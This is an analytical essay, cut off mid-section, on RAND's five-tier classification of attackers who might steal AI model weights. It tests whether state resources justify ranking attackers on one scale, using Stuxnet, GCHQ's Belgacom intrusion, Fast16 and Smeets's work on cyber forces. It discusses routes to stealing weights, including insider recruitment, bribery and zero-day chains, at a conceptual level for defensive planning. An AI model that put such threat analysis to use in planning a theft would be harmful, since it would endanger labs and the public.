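# Do State Resources Justify Ranking Attackers on a Single Scale?

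## How RAND ranks attackers and what one ranking assumes

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so companies that build the most capable models keep their weights secret. To plan that protection, they need a view of who might try to steal the weights. One widely used classification comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report sorts attacking operations into five tiers, from a hobbyist with a few spare days to the largest projects of the most powerful states, and assumes that each tier can do everything the tier below it can. Real attackers may not fit that assumption. A state has more money and people than a criminal gang, but it may also have more to lose from exposure, and its money may not buy the access that a company's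 own senior researcher already has.

Theft matters because it lets the thief skip nearly everything that made the model expensive. Training takes enormous computing power, large datasets and many unpublished techniques. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) on the 2024 estimate. Besides the computing power to run the model, someone who has stolen the weights needs only its architecture, the plan by which its parts connect, and may be able to work that out from the weights. The developer's monitoring and restrictions don't come with the stolen file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on the theft of research ideas, notes that a stolen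 weight file works at once, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. There is already demand for what the weights contain. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies extracted capabilities from American models by distillation. This means training one model on the answers of another, which produces an imitation rather than the original that theft would yield. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

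### The five tiers and the five levels

RAND calls its tiers operational capacity (OC) categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each definition specifies a number of people, a length of time, a budget for a single operation, and the infrastructure and access the attackers already have. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level should withstand operations in the OC category with the same number.

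| Tier | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access but few resources | SL3 |
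| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same state resources, with infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

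RAND describes its tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and the figures that define them are upper limits. An operation belongs in OC3, for example, if it is roughly comparable to or weaker than one run by ten professionals over some months with a budget of $1 million.

The tiers also measure what goes into an operation. Budgets rise from tier to tier by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100, but an OC5 operation is not necessarily a hundred times as capable as an OC4 one. The ranking is ordinal, meaning that it orders operations from weaker to stronger without measuring the gaps between them. OC3 and OC4 have the same budget per person, $100,000, although the OC4 team works for longer. They differ largely in what the budget does not have to cover. A state operation starts with its infrastructure in place and its own country's law on its side, and it can call on people trained in human intelligence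 and physical operations as well as in computer security. RAND notes that for attackers who maintain such capabilities anyway, one more attack costs far less than developing them would.

RAND's 2024 headcounts may be out of date. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a shift that those figures could not reflect. RAND's wording can still cover such operators, because the test is whether an operation is comparable to 100 experienced people, and a lone operator whose AI agents do the work of 100 could pass it. But that operator would still lack legal cover and a tap on the telephone network. They would be at OC4 in labor and roughly OC2 in everything else, so no single tier would describe them well.

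Even without AI, OC3 is the odd tier because it combines two very different kinds of attacker. One is the ten-person gang, which starts with no access to the target. The other is the insider, such as a senior member of the research team, who has legitimate access but much less money and skill than the gang. RAND acknowledges that OC3 is more diverse than the other tiers. It grouped them because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets. Comparable defense budgets don't establish that gangs and insiders are equally capable, and they plainly can't do the same things.

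Each security level includes every control from the levels below it. RAND generally assigned a measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker tier could feasibly carry out the attack that the measure blocks, so the order of the tiers affects when a lab adopts each measure. Insider-threat programs, for example, first appear at SL3 because RAND places insiders in OC3. A lab that stops at SL2 has therefore not planned for insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

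The levels have since been used to assess real companies. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarized a Financial Times report from December 2026 on security assessments that put both companies at or below level 3. That may be enough against criminals but not against skilled hackers working for a government. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in its own risk report that August, the company had said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using novel chains of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed). RAND puts insiders in OC3 and state attackers in OC4 or OC5. Unless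 Anthropic meant only insiders working for a state, it excluded some OC3 attackers but not others.

### Operations, not actors

RAND's tiers classify operations, not actors, so OC5 is not a label for China or the United States. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. The same intelligence service, with the same staff, therefore runs mostly OC4 operations and very few OC5 ones.

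RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A $1 billion operation spread over four years would take about 7 percent of a budget that size each year, so a large state could afford several at once but not a hundred.

In the lower tiers too, an attacker's rank depends on both who they are and how hard they try. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it runs an untargeted or low-priority attack, and an experienced hacker who attacks many targets at random counts as OC1.

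A lab's threat tier therefore depends on how much effort a government would devote to that lab in particular, and a list of hostile governments is not enough to determine it. The definition refers to the resources of a single operation, not those of the whole state. A country may employ a great many hackers, but an OC4 operation is comparable to a hundred people working for a year. Anyone who argues that a state could get an insider if it wanted one has to specify whether they mean an operation with $10 million and twelve months or one with $1 billion and as long as it takes.

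### One scale by definition

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, preexisting access to the target, and infrastructure, but writes that "we simplify these factors into a single scale." "By definition," it adds, "each category includes the capacities of all preceding ones."

The definition of the tiers may not fit every real operation. An OC4 operation has, by definition, every capacity of an OC3 operation, including the access that the disgruntled senior researcher has. None of the listed OC4 resources guarantees that access. The hundred-person team includes specialists in human intelligence, who might or might not recruit such a researcher. If a state spends its year and its $10 million without finding a recruit, its operation matches the OC4 figures but lacks a capacity that the definition requires. One could insist that it was never an OC4 operation,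 but then the tiers would be very hard to use, since a defender would have to know how the recruitment went before naming the tier. It is more sensible to treat monotonicity as an idealization and ask how often it holds.

RAND's five factors do not include an attacker's willingness to take risks. The feasibility scores that experts gave each attack do reflect it, because RAND counted an attack as feasible only to the extent that the attacker would go ahead with it given the costs and risks. RAND also tells readers to find the tier that "best fits" the operation they fear and to adapt their defenses where the fit is poor, which suggests that RAND treats the tiers as approximations.

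### Dominance and nesting

Testing the single-scale approximation requires scoring attackers separately on the dimensions it leaves out. An attacker profile lists these scores for one attacker, for example on skill, insider access, patience and willingness to take risks. Because effort varies so much between operations, a careful profile describes an attacker's behavior in one class of operation, and the same state might need two profiles.

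One attacker dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. With profiles a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and b = (b₁, …, bₙ), attacker A dominates attacker B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i. Dominance makes ranking easy, because nobody has to decide how much patience is worth a point of skill. But it is very demanding, because A doesn't dominate B if B scores higher on even one dimension, and every dimension added to the profile is another chance for that to happen.

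RAND's stipulation, though, is about what each tier can do. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to get closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Suppose each vector requires some minimum score on each dimension. A vector is open to an attacker who meets all its minimums. The tiers have nested attack sets if every vector open to a lower tier is also open to each higher tier.

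If attacker A scores at least as high as attacker B on every quality, A meets every minimum that B meets, so A can carry out any attack that B can. This assumes that all requirements are minimums and that having more of a quality never hurts. The assumption is usually reasonable, but the number of people involved can be an exception, because a thousand people have more trouble keeping a secret than one person does.

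Nesting does not guarantee that one attacker dominates another by scoring at least as high on every dimension. In an invented example with scores from 1 to 5, a state has 5 for skill, 5 for patience and 2 for willingness to take risks, while a criminal gang has 3, 2 and 5. Neither dominates, because the state is more skilled and patient but the gang is more willing to take risks. The table lists five attacks and the minimum scores each requires.

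| Attack | Skill | Patience | Risk | Open to the state (5, 5, 2)? | Open to the gang (3, 2, 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee out of a password | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiting a known flaw in software the lab has not updated | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Quietly bribing a contractor | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Chaining several zero-days | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Armed break-in at a data center | 2 | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |

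If the break-in is left out, the state can carry out all four remaining attacks and the gang can carry out only three of them. Ranking the state above the gang is then correct, even though the state does not dominate the gang, which is more reckless. None of the four attacks requires recklessness.

Adding the break-in, one of RAND's 38 vectors, back to the list of attacks breaks the ranking, even though the attackers haven't changed. In this example, a break-in takes modest skill, little patience and complete indifference to consequences, so the gang would try it but the state would not. Each attacker can now do something the other cannot, so ranking either above the other would violate the nesting condition.

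Dominance is thus sufficient for a valid ranking but not necessary. A critic who shows that states are cautious or badly organized has shown that they do not dominate. To break the ranking, the critic must also identify an attack that would help someone get the weights and that requires more boldness, or more of whatever else is lacking, than a state will supply. A defender of the ranking only has to claim that no usable attack depends on something states are worse at. Whether the ranking holds can vary by target. If guards make a break-in hopeless, that row drops out of the table and the state ranks above the gang again.

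RAND's OC3 contains a similar pair, a gang and an insider. The gang has more skill and money and the insider has more access, so neither dominates. RAND scored each attack by whichever actor in a tier is most capable of it, so OC3's attack set combines the gang's and the insider's. The tiers nest only if an OC4 operation can do everything that either of them can. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If the tiers do not nest, a lab that closed only the routes a state would use could still lose its weights to an employee.

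Defenders of the ranking hold that a large state program can obtain insiders, patience and skill whenever it wants them, so its resources make it at least as capable as lesser attackers in every other respect. On this view, the tiers nest in fact as well as by definition, with each tier able to do whatever those below it can. Critics reply that organizational limits, aversion to risk and competing priorities leave even the strongest states weak in some respects, so they cannot carry out some attacks that lesser attackers can. Others treat the tiers as a planning device that is useful if it leads labs to build good defenses, whether or not states can do everything lesser attackers can.

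## The argument that state resources supply every other capability

The case for ranking states above everyone else begins with the fact that many of an attacker's qualities have a price. Skilled people work for salaries, brokers sell zero-days, and a contractor with money troubles may take a bribe. An attacker with enough money could therefore raise a low score on almost any dimension of its profile, and no gang or employee has as much money as a large state. In full, the argument runs:

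1. An attacker can exchange money, staff, time and legal power for skill, access and patience.
2. A large state program has more money, staff, time and legal power than any lesser attacker.
3. When such a program lacks something that an operation needs, it can develop it, buy it, or recruit someone who has it.
4. It will do so whenever the target matters enough.
5. So it scores at least as high as every lesser attacker on every dimension that matters, and total resources put attackers in the right order.

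No single source makes this whole argument. The claim that states have the most resources is well documented. Besides the American figures, RAND reports that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations and that the FBI's director implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. An American advisory board made much of the case for the third premise in 2013. The general claim that resources convert into every other capability and the claim that states will always bother to convert them are both reconstructions. RAND needs neither claim, because it defines each tier to include the ones below.

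The argument needs the premise about willingness. RAND's feasibility scores take willingness into account, so a state that could bribe an engineer but never would gets a low score. The list of things that resources buy leaves out willingness to take risks, rightly, because a bigger budget doesn't obviously make anyone more willing to take them. A defender of the argument has to say either that willingness to take risks doesn't matter for stealing weights or that a state can hire someone else to take the risks.

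Turning money into other capabilities also takes time. Training skilled staff takes years, and a recruiter may need months to win someone's trust. Patience is probably the easiest quality for a state to supply, since it pays its staff whether or not an operation produces anything this year, while a gang has to live on its takings. But a capability that a state could eventually obtain with enough money may still be out of reach within the time and budget of a single OC4 operation.

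### The Defense Science Board and the Mossad

The fullest earlier version of the argument is in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report ranks attackers in six tiers by skill and resources. It is based on an 18-month study in which a task force of 24 members heard more than 50 briefings.

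| Tier | Attackers | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Users of other people's tools | Run malicious code that someone else wrote |
| II | More experienced attackers | Build their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | Thieves of personal and corporate data | Discover and use unknown flaws, then sell what they steal |
| IV | Criminal or state teams | Do similar work as organized, well-funded professionals |
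| V | States | Plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States | Combine hacking with spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, in many operations at once |

The important division is between Tiers IV and V. Attackers up to Tier IV look for vulnerabilities that already exist, so they depend on somebody's mistake. Those in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and several years creating vulnerabilities, even in systems that are otherwise well protected. In 2013 the board thought that only a few countries could do this, and named the United States, China and Russia. Here resources do substitute for a mistake by the product's maker, because the state can tamper with the product itself.

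The board's example is a Soviet operation that American intelligence called GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen modified IBM Selectric typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a metal bar inside each one with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The device used integrated circuits unlike any that engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen. It sent data in short bursts to evade American detection equipment and used parts of the typewriter as an antenna. The Americans learned of it only because another country's intelligence service, which had suffered a similar attack, tipped them off. Even then, about 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week and used X-rays to find the modification.

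GUNMAN shows how legal power can give a state access to a target's equipment. The typewriters had to pass through Soviet customs, where Soviet officers could handle them without interference. Legal power is most useful for this on a state's own territory. A foreign government has no customs officers in California, although it may control a factory that makes a lab's equipment or a border that the lab's staff cross. RAND says organizations have a much harder time protecting weights from an intelligence service that is willing to use state power on its own soil. How useful legal power is therefore depends on where the target is, which a single score for resources can't show.

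The board ranks actors, whereas RAND ranks operations. The board says higher-tier attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among lesser attackers and partly to avoid exposing their best techniques. A defender who finds a crude phishing email therefore can't conclude that a lower-tier attacker sent it. This account also supports nesting, since the board assumes that a state can use any method an ordinary criminal uses.

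The board writes that one might argue that Tier VI methods, given enough time, would penetrate almost any target. It adds that doing so is expensive, and that Tier VI differs from Tier V in having the funds, people and equipment to run many such operations concurrently. Even that capacity is limited. At RAND's figure of 1,000 people per OC5 operation, 175,000 hackers would be enough for 175 operations at once. Yet even the most advanced states carry out very few, so something other than the number of hackers must be limiting them.

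Two features of the board's report weaken its support for dominance. First, none of its six tier descriptions mentions an employee acting alone. Human sources appear only as instruments of a Tier VI state, so the report never compares a state with a disgruntled researcher, which is the comparison that is hardest to fit into RAND's ranking. Second, the board concludes that defenses alone can't stop Tier V and VI attackers, but that the United States can deter them because they are a few states with a great deal to lose. It says that terrorist organizations and lone attackers will not be deterred. The board therefore treats its strongest attackers as less willing to take risks than some weaker ones. This doesn't refute the ranking, which covers only skill and resources, but the report can't be cited as evidence of dominance on every dimension.

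States might get around their own caution by using proxies. The board notes that governments may employ non-state groups, which then gain access to higher-tier capabilities. A government that wouldn't send its own officers to break into a building could perhaps pay a gang to do it. This is the best available reply to the objection about boldness, but it works only if the government believes nobody will trace the gang back to it.

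James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented a much better-known version of the same idea as a joke in *This World of Ours*, a 2014 essay for the computing magazine *;login:*. He complained that security researchers invent elaborate villains with "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers," and offered a simpler threat model in which "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad." A good password and some common sense will probably protect you from anyone other than the Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In a table of threats and solutions, he suggests defending against the Mossad with magical amulets, or by faking your own death and moving into a submarine, but warns that neither will help.

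Mickens uses a joke about the Mossad to make the serious point that blocking one route to a target accomplishes little against an attacker who can choose among all of them. His Mossad doesn't have to break an encrypted connection, because it can swap the victim's phone for a phone-shaped piece of uranium and then buy the victim's belongings at the estate sale.

But the essay offers no evidence that real agencies can always switch routes so freely. Its purpose was to persuade researchers to work on passwords instead of exotic attacks. Mickens's sentence about the agency also begins "If the Mossad wants your data," which assumes the agency is willing to use its resources. Someone planning a lab's defenses has to ask how badly a state wants this particular data and what it would give up to get it. Two categories are also too few for this planning, since a lab that can't keep out the most determined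 state may still keep out a less determined one.

### Low marginal costs and hidden operations

RAND supports the argument better with the economics of repeated attacks. When a state already has a capability, its decision to attack one more target depends on the marginal cost, the extra expense of that attack alone. Analysts often estimate an attack's feasibility from what it would cost from scratch, which is misleading for such a state. RAND gives the example of $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser.

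Suppose, as an invented example, that a state has spent $50 million on a team and its tools, and that each use costs another $200,000. Over 100 operations the average cost is $700,000, but the state can mount the next one for $200,000. A gang starting from nothing would need $50.2 million. An OC4 operation with a budget of $10 million couldn't have paid for the tools either, but it can easily afford to use those the state already has. A state operation can therefore be far more capable than its own budget suggests, which is a strong reason to rank states above gangs in skill and infrastructure.

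The reasoning applies less well to access. A state can use a trained team or a system for intercepting communications against one lab after another, but an engineer recruited at one company is usually no help at the next. The state keeps its recruiters, their training and their cover identities, but it still has to find a suitable person at each target. Tools don't last either, because every use of a zero-day gives the victim a chance to find it, and the vendor can then fix it everywhere. The Defense Science Board's remark that states save their best techniques implies that they see this as a drawback.

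RAND also notes that most sophisticated long-term intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND infers that analyzing only detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks, and that capable actors probably have methods that outsiders don't know about.

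RAND offers all this as a reason for defenders to be cautious, and it is a sound one. It is a weaker reason to believe in dominance. Secrecy explains why there might be no public case of a state doing something, which weakens an objection that relies on the lack of cases, but it doesn't show that secret cases exist.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that states can carry out a certain attack, and assumes that if they can, they have done so ten times. If each use had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If states can't carry out the attack, the chance of hearing nothing is 100 percent. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the defender's estimate to about 26 percent. In general, if q is the chance that one use becomes public and n is the number of uses, the estimate becomes (1 − q)ⁿ / (1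 + (1 − q)ⁿ), which is never above 50 percent, however good states are at keeping secrets. If each use had only a one in a hundred chance of becoming public, the estimate would fall to about 47 percent.

The experts, by contrast, told RAND that hidden attacks exist, and their testimony is good evidence that states attack more often than the public record suggests. Still, a state could run thousands of secret operations without ever having tried, or managed, some particular kind. Unknown methods don't settle the matter either, because they add to the attacks that only a state can carry out. But nesting fails if a lesser attacker can carry out even one attack that a state can't. Secrecy also hides failures, since an agency that spends a year trying to recruit an engineer and fails has good reason to keep quiet about it.

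Operations that surface long afterwards provide better evidence. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a sabotage program used in a 2005 attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, the program altered other software as it ran, so high-precision engineering and physics calculations came out slightly wrong. It copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would not discover the sabotage. If it found certain security products, it did not install itself. One likely target was LS-DYNA, simulation software that Iran has reportedly used in nuclear weapons work. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certain that a state was behind the program and likely that it was the United States.

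Fast16, a state-grade sabotage tool, supports the secrecy argument because it escaped public analysis for about 21 years. It also fits the Defense Science Board's description of states using simple methods where those suffice, since it was very sophisticated but spread through default and weak passwords. SentinelOne concluded that states had fully developed such tools by the mid-2000s. The company's evidence is code, which bears on skill and preparation, so other evidence is needed to show whether states can get people inside a target whenever they want.

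### Stuxnet

The best illustration of the argument is Stuxnet, which combined advanced code with a human source. Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It became public in 2010, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, so the attackers couldn't break in directly from abroad.

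Writing the code alone took unusual skill. As Schneier explained in an earlier post, Stuxnet spread mainly on USB sticks, which let it reach machines on isolated networks. It exploited four zero-days and some known flaws. It did no damage to the Windows computers it infected, but searched for one model of Siemens controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery.

To design sabotage that would damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers also had to know how the Iranians ran them, including the methods and settings they used to control pressure. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, points out that engineers often carry such knowledge in their heads and pass it on in person, so a hacker can't find it on any computer. Getting it takes human espionage, which is expensive and risky. Slayton considers intelligence, rather than software, the operation's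 main expense.

The attackers also needed a way into the plant. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) summarizes a two-year investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which identified Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, as the person who released the worm there. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited him in 2005, about two years before the sabotage. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. The newspaper's sources included 19 people who work for the Dutch intelligence services. It also reported that the Dutch government of the day did not know of his role.

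Several details remain in doubt. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports both the claim that Van Sabben installed a water pump carrying the worm and the objection from Ralph Langner, who analyzed Stuxnet in depth, that a water pump can't carry a copy of it. Earlier accounts said the worm arrived on a USB stick, and in 2019 de Volkskrant credited an Iranian engineer. Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, suggests the infection probably had several phases and that Van Sabben delivered an early version. Whether or not the pump carried the worm, both of de Volkskrant's accounts involve a recruited engineer with access to the plant.

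It is unclear whether Van Sabben knew what he was delivering. If he didn't, the case helps the argument for dominance, because it suggests that a state may only need someone with legitimate access who will do a small favor or install equipment without asking much about it. Far more people would do that than would knowingly betray their employer.

The case gives less support to the idea that a state can produce access at will. The United States and Israel had two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and they still had to ask the Dutch for help. The Dutch in turn had to find a man who already had the technical background, the business in Iran and the family connection. Money and skill helped them find and recruit him, but didn't give him that background or those connections. If no such person had existed, the sponsors might have found another route or waited longer, and we can't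 tell which from one success.

The reported cost places Stuxnet at the top of RAND's scale. One of de Volkskrant's sources said Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had put the development cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. Two prominent malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the amount, and Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated. The figure could be far too high, or it could cover years of shared work on tools and intelligence. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) traces military cyberattacks to the 1990s, so the sponsors had earlier work to draw on. The marginal cost of Stuxnet may therefore have been much lower than the total.

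If the reported figure is roughly right, the Stuxnet operation cost at least $1 billion, the ceiling for OC5. It also took two years from recruitment to sabotage, while RAND allows an OC4 operation only one. Stuxnet is therefore evidence of what a state can obtain for a top-priority target, but very weak evidence of what an OC4 operation can obtain. Yet RAND's ranking places every OC4 operation above every insider.

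The sources also disagree about what the money bought. According to DutchNews.nl, Stuxnet delayed the Iranian program by several years. Slayton puts the setback at less than three months and thinks the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. She doesn't conclude that it was irrational, because both sides valued the fate of the nuclear program at much more than they spent, and she warns that a determined adversary may be willing to pay such costs again. Her analysis is about the best support in these sources for the premise that states will make the effort when the target matters enough, though she is a critic of the idea that attackers have the advantage.

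Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), also drew a mixed lesson. He thought cyberweapons slightly increase the power of stronger actors over weaker ones, because turning a software flaw into a working weapon is so complicated. Many commentators had taken Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that such weapons would let the weak threaten the strong. Lindsay's view supports ranking states above gangs. But he also found that the same complexity makes attack harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assume, and that considerable technical and social uncertainty limits what these operations can achieve. The description of a later talk at the Hertie School presents Stuxnet as part of about two decades of covert campaigns. On that reading, Stuxnet depended a good deal on continuity, which a state program can sustain more easily than a gang can.

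Some of these limits matter less for the theft of model weights. Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer article behind her policy brief, that the attacker's advantage declines when the target is physical machinery rather than an information network. A thief who wants weights only has to copy a file, and doesn't need to know how to break a centrifuge unnoticed. The most expensive part of Stuxnet may therefore have no equivalent in the theft of a model, which would make the theft easier for states.

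If stealing weights takes less specialist knowledge than sabotaging Natanz, the theft is easier for other attackers too, and access makes up more of what they need. Stuxnet's sponsors needed an ally's help and about two years to get from recruiting an engineer to sabotaging the plant. A senior researcher with permission to use the weights already has inside access without spending anything, while an OC4 operation has twelve months and $10 million to gain a comparable position.

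## The argument that organization limits what states can buy

Critics of the single ranking argue that resources become capability only through organizations that hire people, coordinate their work, approve operations and choose targets, and that a rich state can do any of this badly. An OC4 operation's $10 million, for example, cannot get anyone into a lab until an organization has turned it into staff, tools and a plan. A state may also be too cautious to use the capability it has built, or may have more urgent uses for it than stealing from an AI company. On this view, a state's budget sets an upper limit on what it could do to a lab, and what it can actually do may be much less.

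The political scientist Max Smeets (2022) gives the fullest account of the organizational limits in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, an essay that condenses his book *No Shortcuts*. He was writing about military cyber forces, not AI companies, and two years before RAND published its tiers, so he was not responding to them. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, and at least a dozen more plan to, but Smeets is puzzled that few of them seem to do much with it. Nakayama (2023), in *No shortcuts*, a review of the book, gives the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few that actively conduct operations.

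Wealth alone does not explain that list. Iran and North Korea are on it, while Germany and the Netherlands are not, though both are far richer and also have cyber commands. But the list reflects willingness as well as ability, since a country that had a capable force but never used it would not appear there.

### Five requirements

Smeets divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, an operation needs staff to register accounts, testers, analysts who know the target's country or company, strategists who can say what the operation is for, and lawyers. When US Cyber Command prepared Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet, lawyers helped write the mission checklist and the authorization process.

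Training these people takes time. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a podcast interview, Smeets described governments that thought a six-week course would be enough for an operator and others that had concluded training takes at least a year. A year is the full length of an OC4 operation, so a state that started hiring when it picked its target would have no time left for the attack. Many of the best hackers learned by playing around when they were young, and militaries have trouble turning that into a curriculum. Skills also fade, and Smeets warns that a unit that once did something difficult may be unable to repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff.

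Exploits, techniques for taking advantage of software flaws, are the easiest of the five to buy, and Smeets thinks they may matter least. He cites Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, who estimated that in 2015 and 2016 the US government was keeping probably dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands, so even the best-funded program can't have been relying on a new one for every target. Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit at the time, said of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in" without any zero-days. He thought success depended above all on knowing a network better than its owners do. No broker sells that knowledge for a particular AI lab, but the lab's own engineers have a good deal of it, which is one reason an insider is so useful to an attacker.

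Preparation also matters more than spending when attackers exploit known flaws. An attacker can use a known flaw until the vendor writes a patch and the victim installs it. Smeets gives an average of just over a month to fix medium-severity flaws in web applications, and 150 days for vendors to patch industrial control systems. To exploit a flaw within a month, a state needs a team already in place when the flaw becomes public, because extra money in the next budget would arrive too late.

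The toolset is the software that attackers use for the rest of the job. It is hard to get right because they must test it before they know exactly what it will encounter. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that predicting what a tool will encounter, and coping with it, is harder than finding an exploitable flaw. In 2017 North Korean state hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment. It used one of the best exploits in the world, which the hackers got for free because it had leaked from American intelligence. It spread worldwide and badly disrupted British hospitals but earned very little money, which Smeets attributes partly to poor development.

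Infrastructure comes in two kinds. Control infrastructure consists of the domain names, servers and accounts that attackers use to run an operation, and they generally have to abandon it after a failure. It can be cheap. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent a little more than $95,000 on infrastructure to attack people involved in the 2016 US election. Preparatory infrastructure takes much longer to build. The British agency GCHQ, for example, maintains a database of the computers used by engineers and system administrators who run networks around the world, because those people have access to so much data. GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, getting deeper each time.

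Attackers also want a cyber range, a simulated network where they can practice and test their tools. Many European ranges cost a few million dollars, but Smeets says the US Army is investing $1 billion in one. A $1 billion range would use up the whole budget of an OC5 operation, so a state has to build it in advance.

Organizational structure is probably the hardest of the five to buy, because it consists of rules and habits. Armed forces like standard procedures, which make results predictable and keep operations legal, but hackers succeed by doing what nobody expects. Legal limits can make this worse. In Germany and the Netherlands, according to Smeets, a cyber command needs a parliamentary mandate to act and can't operate in peacetime. Staff who may never hack anyone get little practice and have good reason to leave for a private company. At the time of the interview, the Dutch cyber command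 had never deployed independently, although the country has a well-respected intelligence service. Smeets looks for close integration of the military with the intelligence services, as in Britain's National Cyber Force, because it gives people real work every day.

He also stresses that an advanced operation has many steps and can fail at any of them, so small differences in competence multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that stealing weights from outside takes six steps. A state team that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would complete all six 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), while a gang that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time would complete them only 12 percent of the time. Difficult coordination therefore favors the state over the gang. But an insider may have only two steps left, and at 80 percent for each would succeed 64 percent of the time, more often than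 the state despite being less competent. Three independent attempts would raise the state's chance to about 90 percent, but in practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a lab that notices the first one will be harder to attack the second time.

### Inside a Chinese contractor

Smeets mostly describes what governments in general find difficult. Evidence from inside a working program is much rarer, especially for China. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) explains that Chinese authorities can block data about the country's companies from leaving China. But in February 2024 someone posted more than 570 files, images and chat messages from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese police, intelligence and military agencies.

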